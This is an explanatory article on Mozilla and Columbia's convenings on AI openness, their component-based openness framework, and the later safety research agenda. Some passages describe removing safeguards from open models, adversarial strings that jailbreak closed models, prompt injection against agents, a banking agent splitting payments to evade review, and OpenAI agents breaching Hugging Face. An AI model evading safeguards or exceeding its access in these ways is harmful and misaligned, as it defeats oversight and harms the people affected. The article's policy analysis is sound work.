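# Mozilla and Columbia University's convenings on openness in AI and their published framework

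## Who met at Columbia's first convening, and what were they trying to settle?

In 2024, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox web browser, and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics (IGP) held two expert meetings on openness in artificial intelligence, called the Columbia Convenings. The first, on 29 February, dealt with what "open" should mean for AI and led to a framework that describes openness component by component. The second, in San Francisco on 19 November, dealt with safety and led to a research agenda. Both were part of a wider dispute over whether companies should let anyone download the AI models they build. People on all sides use the phrase "open source", which programmers coined for ordinary software and which fits large AI models badly.

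### Why "open source" does not carry over

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is a standard example. To make one, a developer gathers training data, often a large snapshot of the web, and writes code that defines the model's architecture and runs the training. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. As the training code works through the whole dataset, it repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output, to improve the predictions. Separate inference code then runs the finished model.

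A model's weights store what it has learned, and they are easy to share. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), the files are usually smaller than 256 gigabytes. Anyone with the weights and the architecture can run the model on suitable hardware and can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples.

Ordinary software has a simpler structure than AI. A programmer writes source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary file that a machine can run. A vendor can sell the binary and keep the source secret. Open source software comes with its source code, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, has maintained the formal definition since 1998. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists the definition's ten points.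 One of them bans discrimination against persons, groups or fields of endeavour, so a licence that excludes competitors does not meet the definition.

Experts read a program's source code to find out why it behaves as it does, and programmers edit it to change that behavior. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), the paper that came out of the first convening, observes that the idea of modifying the source "becomes fuzzy" for a foundation model, and asks which part of the model would count as the source.

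Some developers say the training data is the equivalent of source code, because training turns data into weights much as a compiler turns source code into a binary. But recompiling a program usually costs little, whereas Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of training a leading model in 2023 at $10 million to $100 million. Other developers object that people can retrain or fine-tune a model without the original dataset.

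That objection favours the weights, since they are what people modify in practice. But nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads code. And if a dataset contained fraudulent material, or someone withdrew consent to the use of their data, Basdevant and colleagues see no trivial way to remove that information from the model without retraining the whole system.

Only the code is source code in the literal sense, and it is of little use to outsiders on its own. When Meta first released its LLaMA model in 2023, it published code but gave the weights only to approved researchers. Until the weights leaked a week later, anyone else would have needed the data and computing power to train the model from scratch.

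Basdevant and colleagues do not take a side, but they report agreement in the literature they surveyed that open weights do not necessarily make a model open source. Meta, for example, calls Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, open source and lets people download the weights, but the licence withholds commercial use from developers with more than 700 million monthly users and forbids training other language models on its outputs. The OSI called the label misleading. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined three years later, in August 2026, came with the "data recipe" that the OSI's newer definition for AI requires. *Openness as Antidote* (2026), from Columbia IGP, one of the hosts, wrongly describes training data as "the code used to train and operate systems".

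### The letter of October 2023

The series began with an open letter. Camille François (a faculty affiliate of IGP), Mark Surman (president of the Mozilla Foundation) and Ayah Bdeir (then a senior adviser at Mozilla) drafted it in October 2023, just before the UK government's AI Safety Summit. Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023) reported more than 1,500 signatories on 7 November, and the total later reached 1,821. They included the AI scientists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, and two serving ministers, Jean-Noël Barrot of France and Audrey Tang of Taiwan.

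In the letter, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, the signatories conceded that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them. They replied that proprietary technology carries the same risks, and that public access and scrutiny have repeatedly made technology safer. They called the belief that tight proprietary control is the only path to safety "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and concluded that openness is "an antidote, not a poison". They argued from the record of earlier technology and cited no evidence about foundation models in particular.

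Seger and colleagues, most of them at research institutes that work on AI governance, doubt that this record is a guide to AI. They agree that open source has served ordinary software well, where releasing the code helps defenders more than attackers. But as AI models grow more capable, they expect releasing them to help attackers more than defenders. Flaws in a foundation model take time and money to find, and the fixes are often complicated and hard to apply. A developer cannot make anyone install a fix, and malicious users have good reason not to. The developer also cannot recall a model after releasing it.

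Attackers gain a lot from access to a model's weights. Users could remove the safety filter from the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. Fine-tuning can restore dangerous abilities that the developer had trained out, without a provider monitoring the process. Researchers have also used the weights of open models to devise strings of characters that made closed models, including GPT-4 and Claude, comply with harmful requests.

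Seger and colleagues thought that the models of 2023 had arguably not crossed the threshold for the most extreme harms, such as help with biological weapons. But they wanted developers to hold back some later, highly capable models, "at least initially", and to pursue the benefits of openness in other ways, such as staged release or special access for researchers and auditors.

The two positions are less opposed than their slogans make them sound. The signatories rejected the idea that secrecy is the *only* safe course, but Seger and colleagues did not hold that idea. The two sides disagreed over whether outside scrutiny of a powerful model's weights fixes more weaknesses than it exposes, which neither had measured in 2023. The convening's paper, by Basdevant and colleagues, also described the opposing case loosely. It cites Seger and colleagues as an example of treating openness as a primary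 driver of threats such as disinformation and non-consensual intimate imagery, although their main worry in the cited work was weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure.

### The meeting of 29 February 2024

Surman, Bdeir and François wanted the coalition behind the letter to do more than sign it. In *IGP and Mozilla Host Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety*, François, Bdeir and Péran (2024) count the letter as the start of the series and say the February meeting was held "with this community". Preparation appears to have begun around November 2023, since Mozilla mentioned six months of work in *Releasing a new paper on openness and artificial intelligence* in May 2024.

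Before the workshop, a subgroup wrote a background document to give participants some shared terms. It included diagrams of the parts of a foundation model. According to *Technical Readout* (Marda, 2024), the organisers later revised these diagrams based on the discussion. At the one-day workshop, participants reviewed earlier attempts to describe openness, some of which grade it, score it or treat it as a yes-or-no matter, and worked towards a framework of their own.

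The Open Source Initiative's *Exploring openness in AI* states that the convening's goal was "not to define Open Source AI". The OSI was running its own process to write a definition, and its executive director, Stefano Maffulli, took part in the convening. His account, *OSI participates in Columbia Convening on openness and AI; first readouts available*, treats the workshop as a source of knowledge for the OSI's definition.

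Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) reports what the participants agreed on:

- Openness can help make AI safe and effective, encourage innovation and competition, and bring in underserved communities.
- It matters throughout the stack, from data and hardware to user interfaces, and not only in the model.
- Policy debate needs more care about benefits and risks. One promising method is to compare the marginal risk of open systems, meaning the risk they add beyond what closed ones already pose.
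- People who favour openness need a stronger community and better organisation.

Anyone who had signed the letter would have accepted the points about benefits and organisation before arriving. The points about the stack and marginal risk are more substantive, because they require both enthusiasts and critics to name the component they mean and the alternative they are comparing it with. In *Policy Readout*, a brief for policymakers, Tiwari (2024) adds that participants acknowledged different risks at different levels of the stack.

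The fullest accounts come from the hosts' side. Bdeir and François wrote the introduction, and Udbhav Tiwari and Nik Marda, who edited the two readouts, both worked for Mozilla, though other participants reviewed their drafts. Maffulli wrote as a participant, but his post mostly summarises the readouts. Open disagreement appears only in an appendix where Basdevant and colleagues list disputes from the literature: whether only OSI-approved licences count as open source, whether developers should release open models in stages, and what to do when users can remove a model's guardrails.

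### Who was in the room

The participant list that Mozilla published has 44 names.

| Type of organisation | Number | Some of the participants |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla and its offshoots | 11 | Mitchell Baker, chairwoman of the Mozilla Foundation; Mark Surman, its president; Justine Tunney, founder of the llamafile project |
| Civil society, open source bodies and policy institutes | 9 | Stefano Maffulli, executive director of the OSI; Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute; Brian Behlendorf, chief AI strategist at the Linux Foundation |
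| Technology companies | 7 | Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta; Irene Solaiman, head of global policy at Hugging Face; Peter Cihon, senior policy manager at GitHub |
| Research labs outside universities | 5 | Stella Biderman, executive director of EleutherAI; Nathan Lambert, scientist at the Allen Institute for AI |
| Universities | 4 | Camille François, Columbia; Sayash Kapoor, doctoral candidate at Princeton |
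| Investors and philanthropy | 4 | John Borthwick, chief executive of Betaworks; Govind Shivkumar, director of investments at Omidyar Network |
| Law, consulting and facilitation | 4 | Adrien Basdevant, lawyer at Entropy Law; Alix Dunn, facilitator, of Computer Says Maybe |

Twelve of the 44 attendees, more than a quarter, had Mozilla ties. Eleven held a Mozilla title or fellowship, and the framework paper lists Mozilla as one of Basdevant's two affiliations. The share was higher among the sixteen people credited on the paper, six of whom had Mozilla ties. At least 19 of the 44 attendees had signed the 2023 letter, based on the 82 signatures that Mozilla displays above the link to the full list.

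The February list has nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, the leading developers of closed models. Cihon, whose employer belongs to Microsoft, came closest to representing such developers. Nobody from Mistral, the French developer of open-weight models, is listed either, although three of its people had signed the letter. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of the second convening, has co-authors from both Google DeepMind and Mistral. The February list also has no Chinese developer and nobody with a government post. It includes none of Seger's co-authors on the case for restriction, although Solaiman, Cihon and Biderman had given them comments.

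Mozilla says it brought together people with "very divergent views and motivations for openness". That description is fair on the question of what openness requires. Maffulli's organisation, the OSI, had publicly refused to call Llama 2 open source, and LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, which made the model. The OSI wants a yes-or-no test, while Solaiman had published a scale with six levels of access. The AI Now Institute, which sent two of its leaders, had co-published a proposal for third-party audits of foundation models before they reach the market, a position quite different in spirit from the letter.

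The list of participants' employers gives little sign of disagreement about whether to release the most capable models at all. It cannot show what each person thought, but Mozilla describes opinions ranging from staged release to opening every part of a system, and calls the group "the openness community". The sceptics' absence was a missed opportunity, because they wanted much the same work done. Seger and colleagues had reproduced Solaiman's scale, called the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy, and asked for a project centred on open source communities to establish what each combination of released components lets people do. If some of the sceptics had helped write the vocabulary, the people most inclined to restrict open models would probably have been more receptive to it.

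### What the convenings published

- **6 March 2024:** Mozilla introduced the first convening and named its participants. The post now bears the date 6 May, which must be a slip, since Mozilla was already referring back to it in March.
- **27 March 2024:** the Technical Readout and the Policy Readout appeared, with an announcement in Mozilla's *Readouts from the Columbia Convening on openness and AI*.
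- **17 May 2024:** Basdevant and colleagues submitted the framework paper to an online repository. Mozilla announced it on 21 May, the week of the AI Seoul Summit.
- **December 2024:** Bdeir, François and Peran (2024), in *A different take on AI safety*, set out the research agenda from the second convening.
- **June 2025:** François and colleagues published that convening's proceedings.
- **2026:** *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, carried a journal version of the framework, François's *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, with LeCun and collaborators from Mozilla and other institutions as co-authors. One of the co-authors presented it to Mozilla's readers in Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI*.

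## How does the framework describe degrees of openness?

The framework lists the parts of an AI system, each of which a developer can release "more or less openly", in the words of Basdevant and colleagues. To describe a system, someone notes which parts outsiders can get and on what terms. The result is a profile, such as open weights with secret training data and a restrictive licence. The framework has no scale for the individual parts, no total score, and no threshold above which a system counts as open. It covers only systems whose weights people can download, which leaves out GPT-4 and other models that run only on servers the developer controls.

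### The model stack

Datasets, code and weights make up the model stack, and an appendix to the paper divides them into 17 parts.

Five of these are datasets or prompts. Pre-training datasets are large, while supervised fine-tuning, which prepares a model for a task such as dialogue, uses smaller ones. Preference datasets record which of several outputs people preferred. Evaluation datasets hold test material, and evaluation prompts are the exact wording testers use to present it to the model. Spacing, punctuation and capital letters in the prompts can noticeably change a model's score. If developers publish their prompts, others can repeat the test and compare models fairly.

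Seven parts are code:

- code that cleans and filters the data
- pre-training code
- the ready-made libraries that training relies on
- fine-tuning code
- inference code
- libraries that spread training over many processors
- frameworks for serving the finished model from the cloud

Other researchers can use the pre-training code to train the same kind of model on different data and see, for instance, which training choices make a model memorise its sources.

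The last five parts are kinds of weights that a developer can release besides the pretrained weights. Intermediate checkpoints are copies saved during training, and task-specific weights are adapted to a particular task. Compressed weights make a model smaller, and adapter weights are small add-ons that change its behaviour. The fifth kind is the weights of a reward model, which learns from preference data to rate outputs. Checkpoints let researchers study how a model develops. EleutherAI, a non-profit lab, published 154 of them for each of the 16 models in its Pythia series.

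Some benefits appear only when a developer opens several parts together. For example, Basdevant and colleagues say that access to the datasets, the architecture and the data quality checks can support research into how best to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more data. This is a good reason not to score openness by adding up points for the 17 parts.

### The system stack and the attributes

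A chatbot consists of more than a model. The system stack adds the infrastructure beneath the model, including the hardware, and the product on top of it, which may include a user interface, a moderation filter and usage logs. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that an interface can hide content filters and so give a skewed impression of the model's performance. If the developer opened the product layer, a tester could tell which refusals came from the model and which came from the filter.

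The paper gives little detail on the infrastructure and product layers. It argues that nobody can judge safety from the model alone, yet its appendix explains the model stack part by part and has no matching entries for the other two layers.

Documentation, licensing and safeguards are attributes, which can apply to any component. A dataset, for example, can have its own documentation and licence, separate from those of the weights.

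- **Documentation** includes model cards, data descriptions and research papers. A record of the computing resources used makes it easier to track a model's carbon footprint.
- **Licensing** sets out what others may do with each part. A clear data licence lets developers judge their legal risk before they use a dataset. Basdevant and colleagues cite research in which more than 70% of the licences for popular datasets on the sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face were "Unspecified".
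- **Safeguards** range from usage policies to safety training and filters. If a developer publishes a safeguard model, a second model that checks what goes into or comes out of the main one, researchers can look for weaknesses in it.

"More open" is harder to interpret for safeguards than for the other items on the list. A more open dataset is one that more people can get, but the safeguards include staged release and gated access, which limit who can get the model. The framework would be clearer if it distinguished between having a safeguard and publishing it.

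### Gradients, scores and yes-or-no tests

The paper sorts earlier attempts to describe openness into three groups. Some place a system on a gradient. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API access (in which other software sends requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. The Columbia framework starts at the fifth level and describes how systems at that level and above differ. An approach from the Digital Public Goods Alliance and UNICEF is closer to the Columbia framework because it grades training data, model and code separately.

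Other projects score models. A group at Radboud University rates chatbots as closed, partly open or fully open on each of 13 criteria, such as training data, licence and peer-reviewed papers. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators, from the data and labour behind a model to its usage policies. Scores make ranking easy, but two models can earn the same total by disclosing different things. EleutherAI objected that scoring turns transparency into a goal in itself, when it should serve other values such as accountability.

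Under a binary approach, a system either passes or fails. The OSI's definition is the main example, and such a test suits anyone who has to decide whether a system deserves a label. Basdevant and colleagues choose the other examples rather carelessly, including Pythia and other model releases, which are not definitions, and the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which has three classes.

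### Laying a standard over the map

The Columbia framework is descriptive and helps people record what a developer has released, whereas a normative standard states what a developer must release to earn a label. Basdevant and colleagues intend others to build such standards on their framework, and they demonstrate this with the Model Openness Framework (MOF), published in March 2024. The MOF lists 17 components, such as datasets, model parameters, inference code and a research paper, and requires an appropriate open licence for each one a developer includes. A Class III (Open Model) release includes the minimum people need to use the model. Class II (Open Tooling) adds more of the development tools, and Class I (Open Science) requires every component.

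The standard covers the model stack well but has no items for most of the system stack. None of its 17 items is a safeguard or belongs to the product layer, so a developer could reach the top class without releasing anything about the filters or interface that users encounter.

The OSI's draft of April 2024, version 0.0.8, took 11 components from the same list and attached licensing requirements to them. The final version, of October 2024, requires four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To provide them, a developer has to release the weights, the code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not have to release the data itself.

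On the Columbia map, the OSI's rule requires open data documentation but permits closed datasets, so a model could meet the rule and still miss Class I of the Model Openness Framework. People who disagree about whether such a model counts as open source can use the map to see that they disagree about one component, the datasets.

Two years after releasing version 1.0 of its definition of open source AI, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) began consulting on the definition's future. The OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to small meetings in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 21 October and in Barcelona on 27 October. The meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not attribute it to anyone. The OSI reported on the first salon on 10 November, and its website still gave version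 1.0 as the definition.

### Two models side by side

Two releases from around the time of the first convening show what the framework adds to a single label. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released its first OLMo models in February 2024.

| Part | OLMo (February 2024) | Llama 2 (July 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Full training datasets | No training datasets |
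| Code | Training and evaluation code | Code for running the model, but not for pre-training it |
| Weights | Final weights and more than 500 intermediate checkpoints | Final weights of the base and chat models |
| Documentation | Research paper and training logs | Research paper and model card |
| Licence | Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence, for code and weights | Meta's own licence, with limits on very large companies and on training other models |

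A researcher can search OLMo's training data to check whether the model has memorised a passage, but cannot do the same with Llama 2. The missing data may hardly matter to a small company building a customer service tool, since Llama 2's licence lets it use the weights. OLMo is at least as open as Llama 2 in every row, so ranking the two would be easy. Ranking is difficult when one developer publishes its data under a restrictive licence and another keeps its data secret but lets anyone use the weights. The framework describes both cases, but readers must decide which matters more. Basdevant and colleagues list identifying which components matter for which use as future work.

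### From draft diagrams to journal article

The framework changed most between March and May 2024. In the Technical Readout, Marda presented draft diagrams with three main headings: artifacts, documentation and distribution. Guardrails were listed as artifacts, along with code, datasets and weights. By May the authors had moved guardrails to the attributes, because they had come to see safety measures as part of the whole system rather than of the model within it. They also added the layers for infrastructure and product. Workshop participants had asked for attributes beyond the model, including hardware. Some of their other suggestions, such as the make-up of the developer's organisation, did not become headings.

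The authors moved away from a scale of openness as they revised the framework. A second draft diagram showed a gradient of levels for each part of the stack, with a path linking choices that depend on one another. To make research reproducible, for example, a developer might need to reach certain levels on code, data and weights together. The text of the May paper keeps the point about combinations but doesn't define levels.

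The 2026 article in *Communications of the ACM* appears to keep the May structure. François and her co-authors again propose a descriptive framework and "intentionally do not present a definitive list of requirements". They put more weight on "shared nomenclature", meaning common terms for researchers, developers, policymakers and civil society. In its summary, Columbia IGP says governance can be open to different degrees, as can data, code, weights and documentation.

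In the Columbia framework, each part has its own gradient of openness, and some parts can be more open than others. A co-author says in a post for Mozilla that the article treats openness as "a gradient rather than a binary". That wording could mislead because Solaiman's gradient is a single line from closed to open.

### Who can use the released parts?

Several critics argue that lists of components measure the wrong thing. *When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) distinguishes between the properties of a release, the actions it allows and the effects people want from it, a distinction taken from *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025). For example, a licence that permits modification is a property, but people also need skills, money and hardware to modify the model. Whether modifying it gives them more autonomy depends on other factors as well.

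They illustrate this with an invented case. An organisation publishes a language model for a minority dialect, with its weights, code, training data and documentation, under permissive licences. A component list would show every part as open. Yet the people who speak the dialect may not know that "open source" means they can alter the model, or may lack the means to do so. Local institutions may adapt it once and then depend on the developer to keep it running. Paris and Rismani want assessors to consider the intended users, their circumstances and how the system will be maintained.

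They criticize component frameworks in general and cite the Columbia paper only on how AI differs from ordinary software. A fictional case cannot show how often openness fails in this way, but the costs that Solaiman and colleagues calculated in early 2025 show that the problem is real. To run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision and full context length, a user needed 12 Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $300,000, not including servers. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, needed about $256,000 of processors. Most people would instead pay a company to run the model on its servers, much as they would use a closed model. For DeepSeek v3, that then cost as little as $0.27 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of new input.

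Solaiman, who had commented on the Columbia paper, and her colleagues go through nearly the same components and ask what resources each one requires, how easy it is to use and how useful it is. This is the best answer to the criticism because it separates the decision to release the weights, which the developer makes, from the price of processors, which is mostly outside the developer's control. If a framework combined the two, a model would count as less open whenever hardware became more expensive.

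Basdevant and colleagues acknowledge that expensive hardware can keep people from adopting even open models, and that openness does not necessarily reduce the dominance of rich labs. But they offer no way to record hardware costs, so a reader of a finished profile would have to find them elsewhere. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models on their own machines, similarly criticises the Radboud criteria and the Model Openness Framework for overlooking the people who adopt and adapt models.

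A broader objection is that openness alone "does not perturb the concentration of power in AI", and that large companies often use talk of openness in ways that increase it, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Why open AI systems are actually closed and why this matters*. Settling that question requires evidence about markets, which a list of components can't provide. But the objection does apply to the Columbia appendix, which throughout lists what more openness "can enable" but not who is in a position to benefit.

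### Openness claims without a threshold

The framework describes degrees of openness without setting a threshold for what counts as open. People want openness for different purposes, including research, competition and security, and each requires different parts of the stack to be open. A single list of requirements would favour some purposes over others, so the authors preferred to offer terms that people with different aims could share and leave the definitions to others. A threshold would also have required LeCun and Maffulli, who are both authors, to agree on whether Llama 2 passed, a difficulty the paper does not mention.

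The framework's drawback is that it sets no standard a developer can fail to meet. Any model with downloadable weights is open to some degree, and its developer can advertise that degree without mentioning the components it withholds. Critics call this "open washing", a term that Basdevant and colleagues use in a heading without offering a test for it. A sceptic can use the framework to ask which components a company means by "open", but needs a standard such as the OSI's to call the company's claim false.

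Having a standard has not stopped companies from claiming that their models are open, either. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* introduces a talk by Gabriel Toscano of Duke University about a "flood" of models labeled open, a year after the OSI published its definition. The OSI can object to a label, but companies are free to ignore the objection.

The vocabulary has still moved in the framework's direction. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), from a British organisation that promotes open technology, records a shift from "open source" to "open weight" and "AI openness". "Open weight" is an improvement because it names the component and anyone can check the claim, but "AI openness" is vaguer than "open source". *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026), a law review article, proposes "open spectrum AI" for systems that are free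 and publicly available to some degree. It shortens the term to "osAI", which most readers will probably take to mean open source AI.

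## What did the second convening say about the safety of open models?

The second Columbia Convening produced plenty of detail on safeguards but very little on their removal. In the earlier framework paper, Basdevant and colleagues had written that safety "must be a core consideration" in any account of openness, but they only listed safeguards as an attribute and left the detail to future work. They also left open what to do about guardrails that users can remove.

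### The meeting of 19 November 2024

Mozilla and IGP held the second convening in San Francisco, nearly nine months after the first. (Columbia IGP mistakenly wrote in 2026 that it took place "the following year".) The next day, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study and test AI, began a meeting in the city. The French government co-sponsored the convening as an official event leading up to its AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and France's minister for AI gave the closing remarks.

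A working group spent six weeks writing a 40-page background document. Bdeir and colleagues say the group had twelve members, although their participant list marks sixteen people as members. The list has 51 names and this time includes officials: France's national coordinator for AI, a senior adviser at the US AI Safety Institute, and Audrey Tang, by then Taiwan's cyber ambassador. Again, nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic was on the list.

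In the June 2025 proceedings, François and colleagues present a research agenda, a map of safety tools and a map of content filters. They wrote mainly for developers who build products on open models, so they concentrated on accidents, careless deployment and misuse by people with little skill, and set aside attacks by skilled adversaries. In their view, the debate about openness dwells on malicious users and overlooks many of today's most pressing risks. For example, hospitals have used transcription tools that added invented treatments and violent remarks to patients' records.

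That focus makes the proceedings useful to developers, but it leaves out much of what worries the critics of open weights.

### The map of safety tools

The map covers the work that follows a model's main training run. François and colleagues list tools for five stages of development: preparing data, tuning the model, filtering, evaluation and monitoring. They do this for each of five kinds of risk: child safety, harmful content, discrimination, privacy, and attacks such as jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its rules.

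The gaps vary by risk. Existing filters for child sexual abuse material compare a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images, so they miss new and AI-generated ones. The working group found no open benchmark for child safety, and laws against possessing such material make test data hard to share. For harmful content in general, developers have many benchmarks but no common standard, and few tools for monitoring a model in use. Most training methods that defend against jailbreaks are research prototypes. For discrimination, the map lists no tools for tuning, filtering or monitoring.

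A tool's inclusion on the map is not an endorsement. François and colleagues note that researchers found faulty or discredited methods in many tools from a similar catalogue kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

### How a content filter works

A content filter checks text against the developer's policies. Most are safeguard models, which the first convening's framework also lists. Suppose a school runs a homework chatbot on an open model, and a pupil asks it for insults about a classmate's religion:

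1. The input filter reads the request and compares it with the school's policies, which include a ban on hate speech.
2. If the filter judges that the request breaks a policy, the chatbot returns a standard refusal, and the main model never receives the request.
3. If the request passes, the main model writes a reply.
4. The output filter checks the reply before the pupil sees it. It may catch an insulting reply to a request that looked harmless.

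Filters can miss harmful requests and block harmless ones. The same filter might block a pupil who asks about the history of religious persecution. The school can adjust the filter's threshold, but a stricter setting blocks more harmless requests along with the harmful ones. Filters can also be biased. Early versions of Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, gave comments higher scores just for containing words such as "Muslim" or "gay".

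Each check takes time and memory, so François and colleagues suggest a small filter for live conversations and a larger, slower one for tasks such as cleaning training data or reviewing logs.

Of the 20 filters and filtering tools compared, 13 work only in English, only one handles images as well as text, and only two give reasons for their decisions. Developers of just four have released the training data, so outsiders who find a bias in one of the others will struggle to trace its source. Most of these tools are not very open by the standards of the first convening's framework.

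### Five research priorities

| Priority | Gap | What participants proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Public participation | Companies usually define harm, and the people affected have little say | Ways for communities to contribute data, test models and report incidents |
| Content filters | Most handle only English text and apply fixed policies, and no standard test compares them | A practical "cookbook", more languages and media, and rules that developers can adjust |
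| Safety tools | Tools are scattered, overlap and often do not work together | A map of tools, standard evaluations and open datasets |
| AI agents | Existing safeguards mostly check text, but agents take actions | A classification of actions and their risks, checks on whole sequences of actions, and rules on liability |
| Definitions of harm | Most lists of harms focus on a system's direct users | Frameworks for particular uses that count everyone the system affects |

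An AI agent carries out tasks with some independence, such as booking a trip or editing a program. Steps that are harmless individually can be harmful together. François and colleagues give the example of a banking agent that can view balances, save payment templates and schedule payments. Together, these abilities would let it move a large sum in instalments too small to trigger a review, and a filter that examines one step at a time would miss the overall transfer.

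Stronger safeguards also make agents less independent, so their users have to do more of the work. Of the agents François and colleagues compared in early 2025, Convergence's Proxy had no defence against malicious instructions hidden in emails or web pages. OpenAI's Operator used a separate model to detect them and required the user to supervise it on sensitive sites.

The discussion of how to define harm includes a comparison with cars. A safety standard may protect the driver but do nothing for pedestrians. Similarly, an AI developer may protect its customers and ignore people who never use the product but whose benefits, policing or medical care depend on it. Participants also insisted that no credible discussion of AI safety can leave out warfare.

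### The case that openness improves safety

The proceedings rest on an argument with three premises:

1. **Safety depends on the whole system.** A transcription error that is a nuisance in a classroom can be dangerous in a hospital. Developers therefore have to consider the filters, the interface and the use, as well as the model.
2. **Openness allows outside scrutiny.** Researchers with access to a model's internals can study why it behaves as it does. Even partial access helps, since some measures of a classifier's accuracy need probability scores that several closed services withhold.
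3. **Openness lets developers share and control their tools.** A small company can adapt an existing filter to its own language, and no provider can change the model underneath without warning.

François and colleagues conclude that openness can make AI safer. Their premises support this modest conclusion, but they present it as something they "find" without having compared the safety records of open and closed systems.

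The third premise is also a better argument for open tools than for open weights, because the developer of a closed model can use an open filter too. The proceedings include a tool, PAPILLON, that uses open models to keep private data out of requests to closed ones.

### Safeguards that users can remove

If safety depends on the whole system, it depends on whoever puts the system together. The school in the example wants its filter to work, but someone who wants the harmful output can download the same model and run it without one.

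Training the model to refuse harmful requests does not solve the problem. People with the weights can often undo such training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

The main objection to the convening's argument is that attackers can remove an open model's safeguards, and the proceedings barely address it. The map of tools includes Tampering Attack Resistance, a method for making safeguards harder to remove, but describes it in only one line. The filters and the cookbook would help honest developers protect their users but would not stop a determined attacker.

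### The reply from marginal risk

Defenders of open models reply that removing a safeguard matters only if it gives an attacker something new. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a method. They dated the paper two days before the first convening, which several of them attended. The method has six steps, which they applied to software that searches other software for security flaws:

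1. **Identify the threat.** Individual hackers, small groups or states could use a model to find flaws to exploit.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already had automated tools for this before open models existed.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Organisations protect their systems in layers, and many pay people who report flaws.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open models.
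5. **Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk.** Defenders can use the same models to find flaws and fix them first.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low. The same method led them to the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image models had already caused considerable harm and plausible defences seemed hard to find. So the method does not automatically favour openness. It also exposed weak evidence in earlier work, since six of the seven misuse studies they examined, a group that included the one by Seger and colleagues, had not completed every step.

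As its designers acknowledge, the method covers only risks that someone has already thought of, and it offers no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release.

### What changes as open models improve

The low estimate for cybersecurity depended on what models could do in early 2024, and open models have since become far more capable. AISI found that the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In October 2026, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. The two estimates use different tests and models, so they do not show that the gap widened again.

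A six-month lag is reassuring only if the closed models of six months ago were not dangerous. In April 2026, AISI found that two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing. By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could carry out sophisticated attacks on software by itself and that simple techniques usually defeated its safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

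A closed model already had similar abilities, but GLM-5.3 made them available without monitoring, to people a closed provider might have refused. The marginal risk from this is much larger than what Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024.

Open models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic first gave its own model to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But defenders need time to get their fixes to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes into working attacks before users had received them.

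Open models also help defenders. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI breached the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Columbia IGP says Hugging Face could not handle the intrusion with closed American models and turned to a Chinese open-weight model to help analyse and contain it. This is a single case, but it supports the claim that defenders benefit from models they can run themselves. The breach also shows that closed developers are not a risk-free baseline for judging open models.

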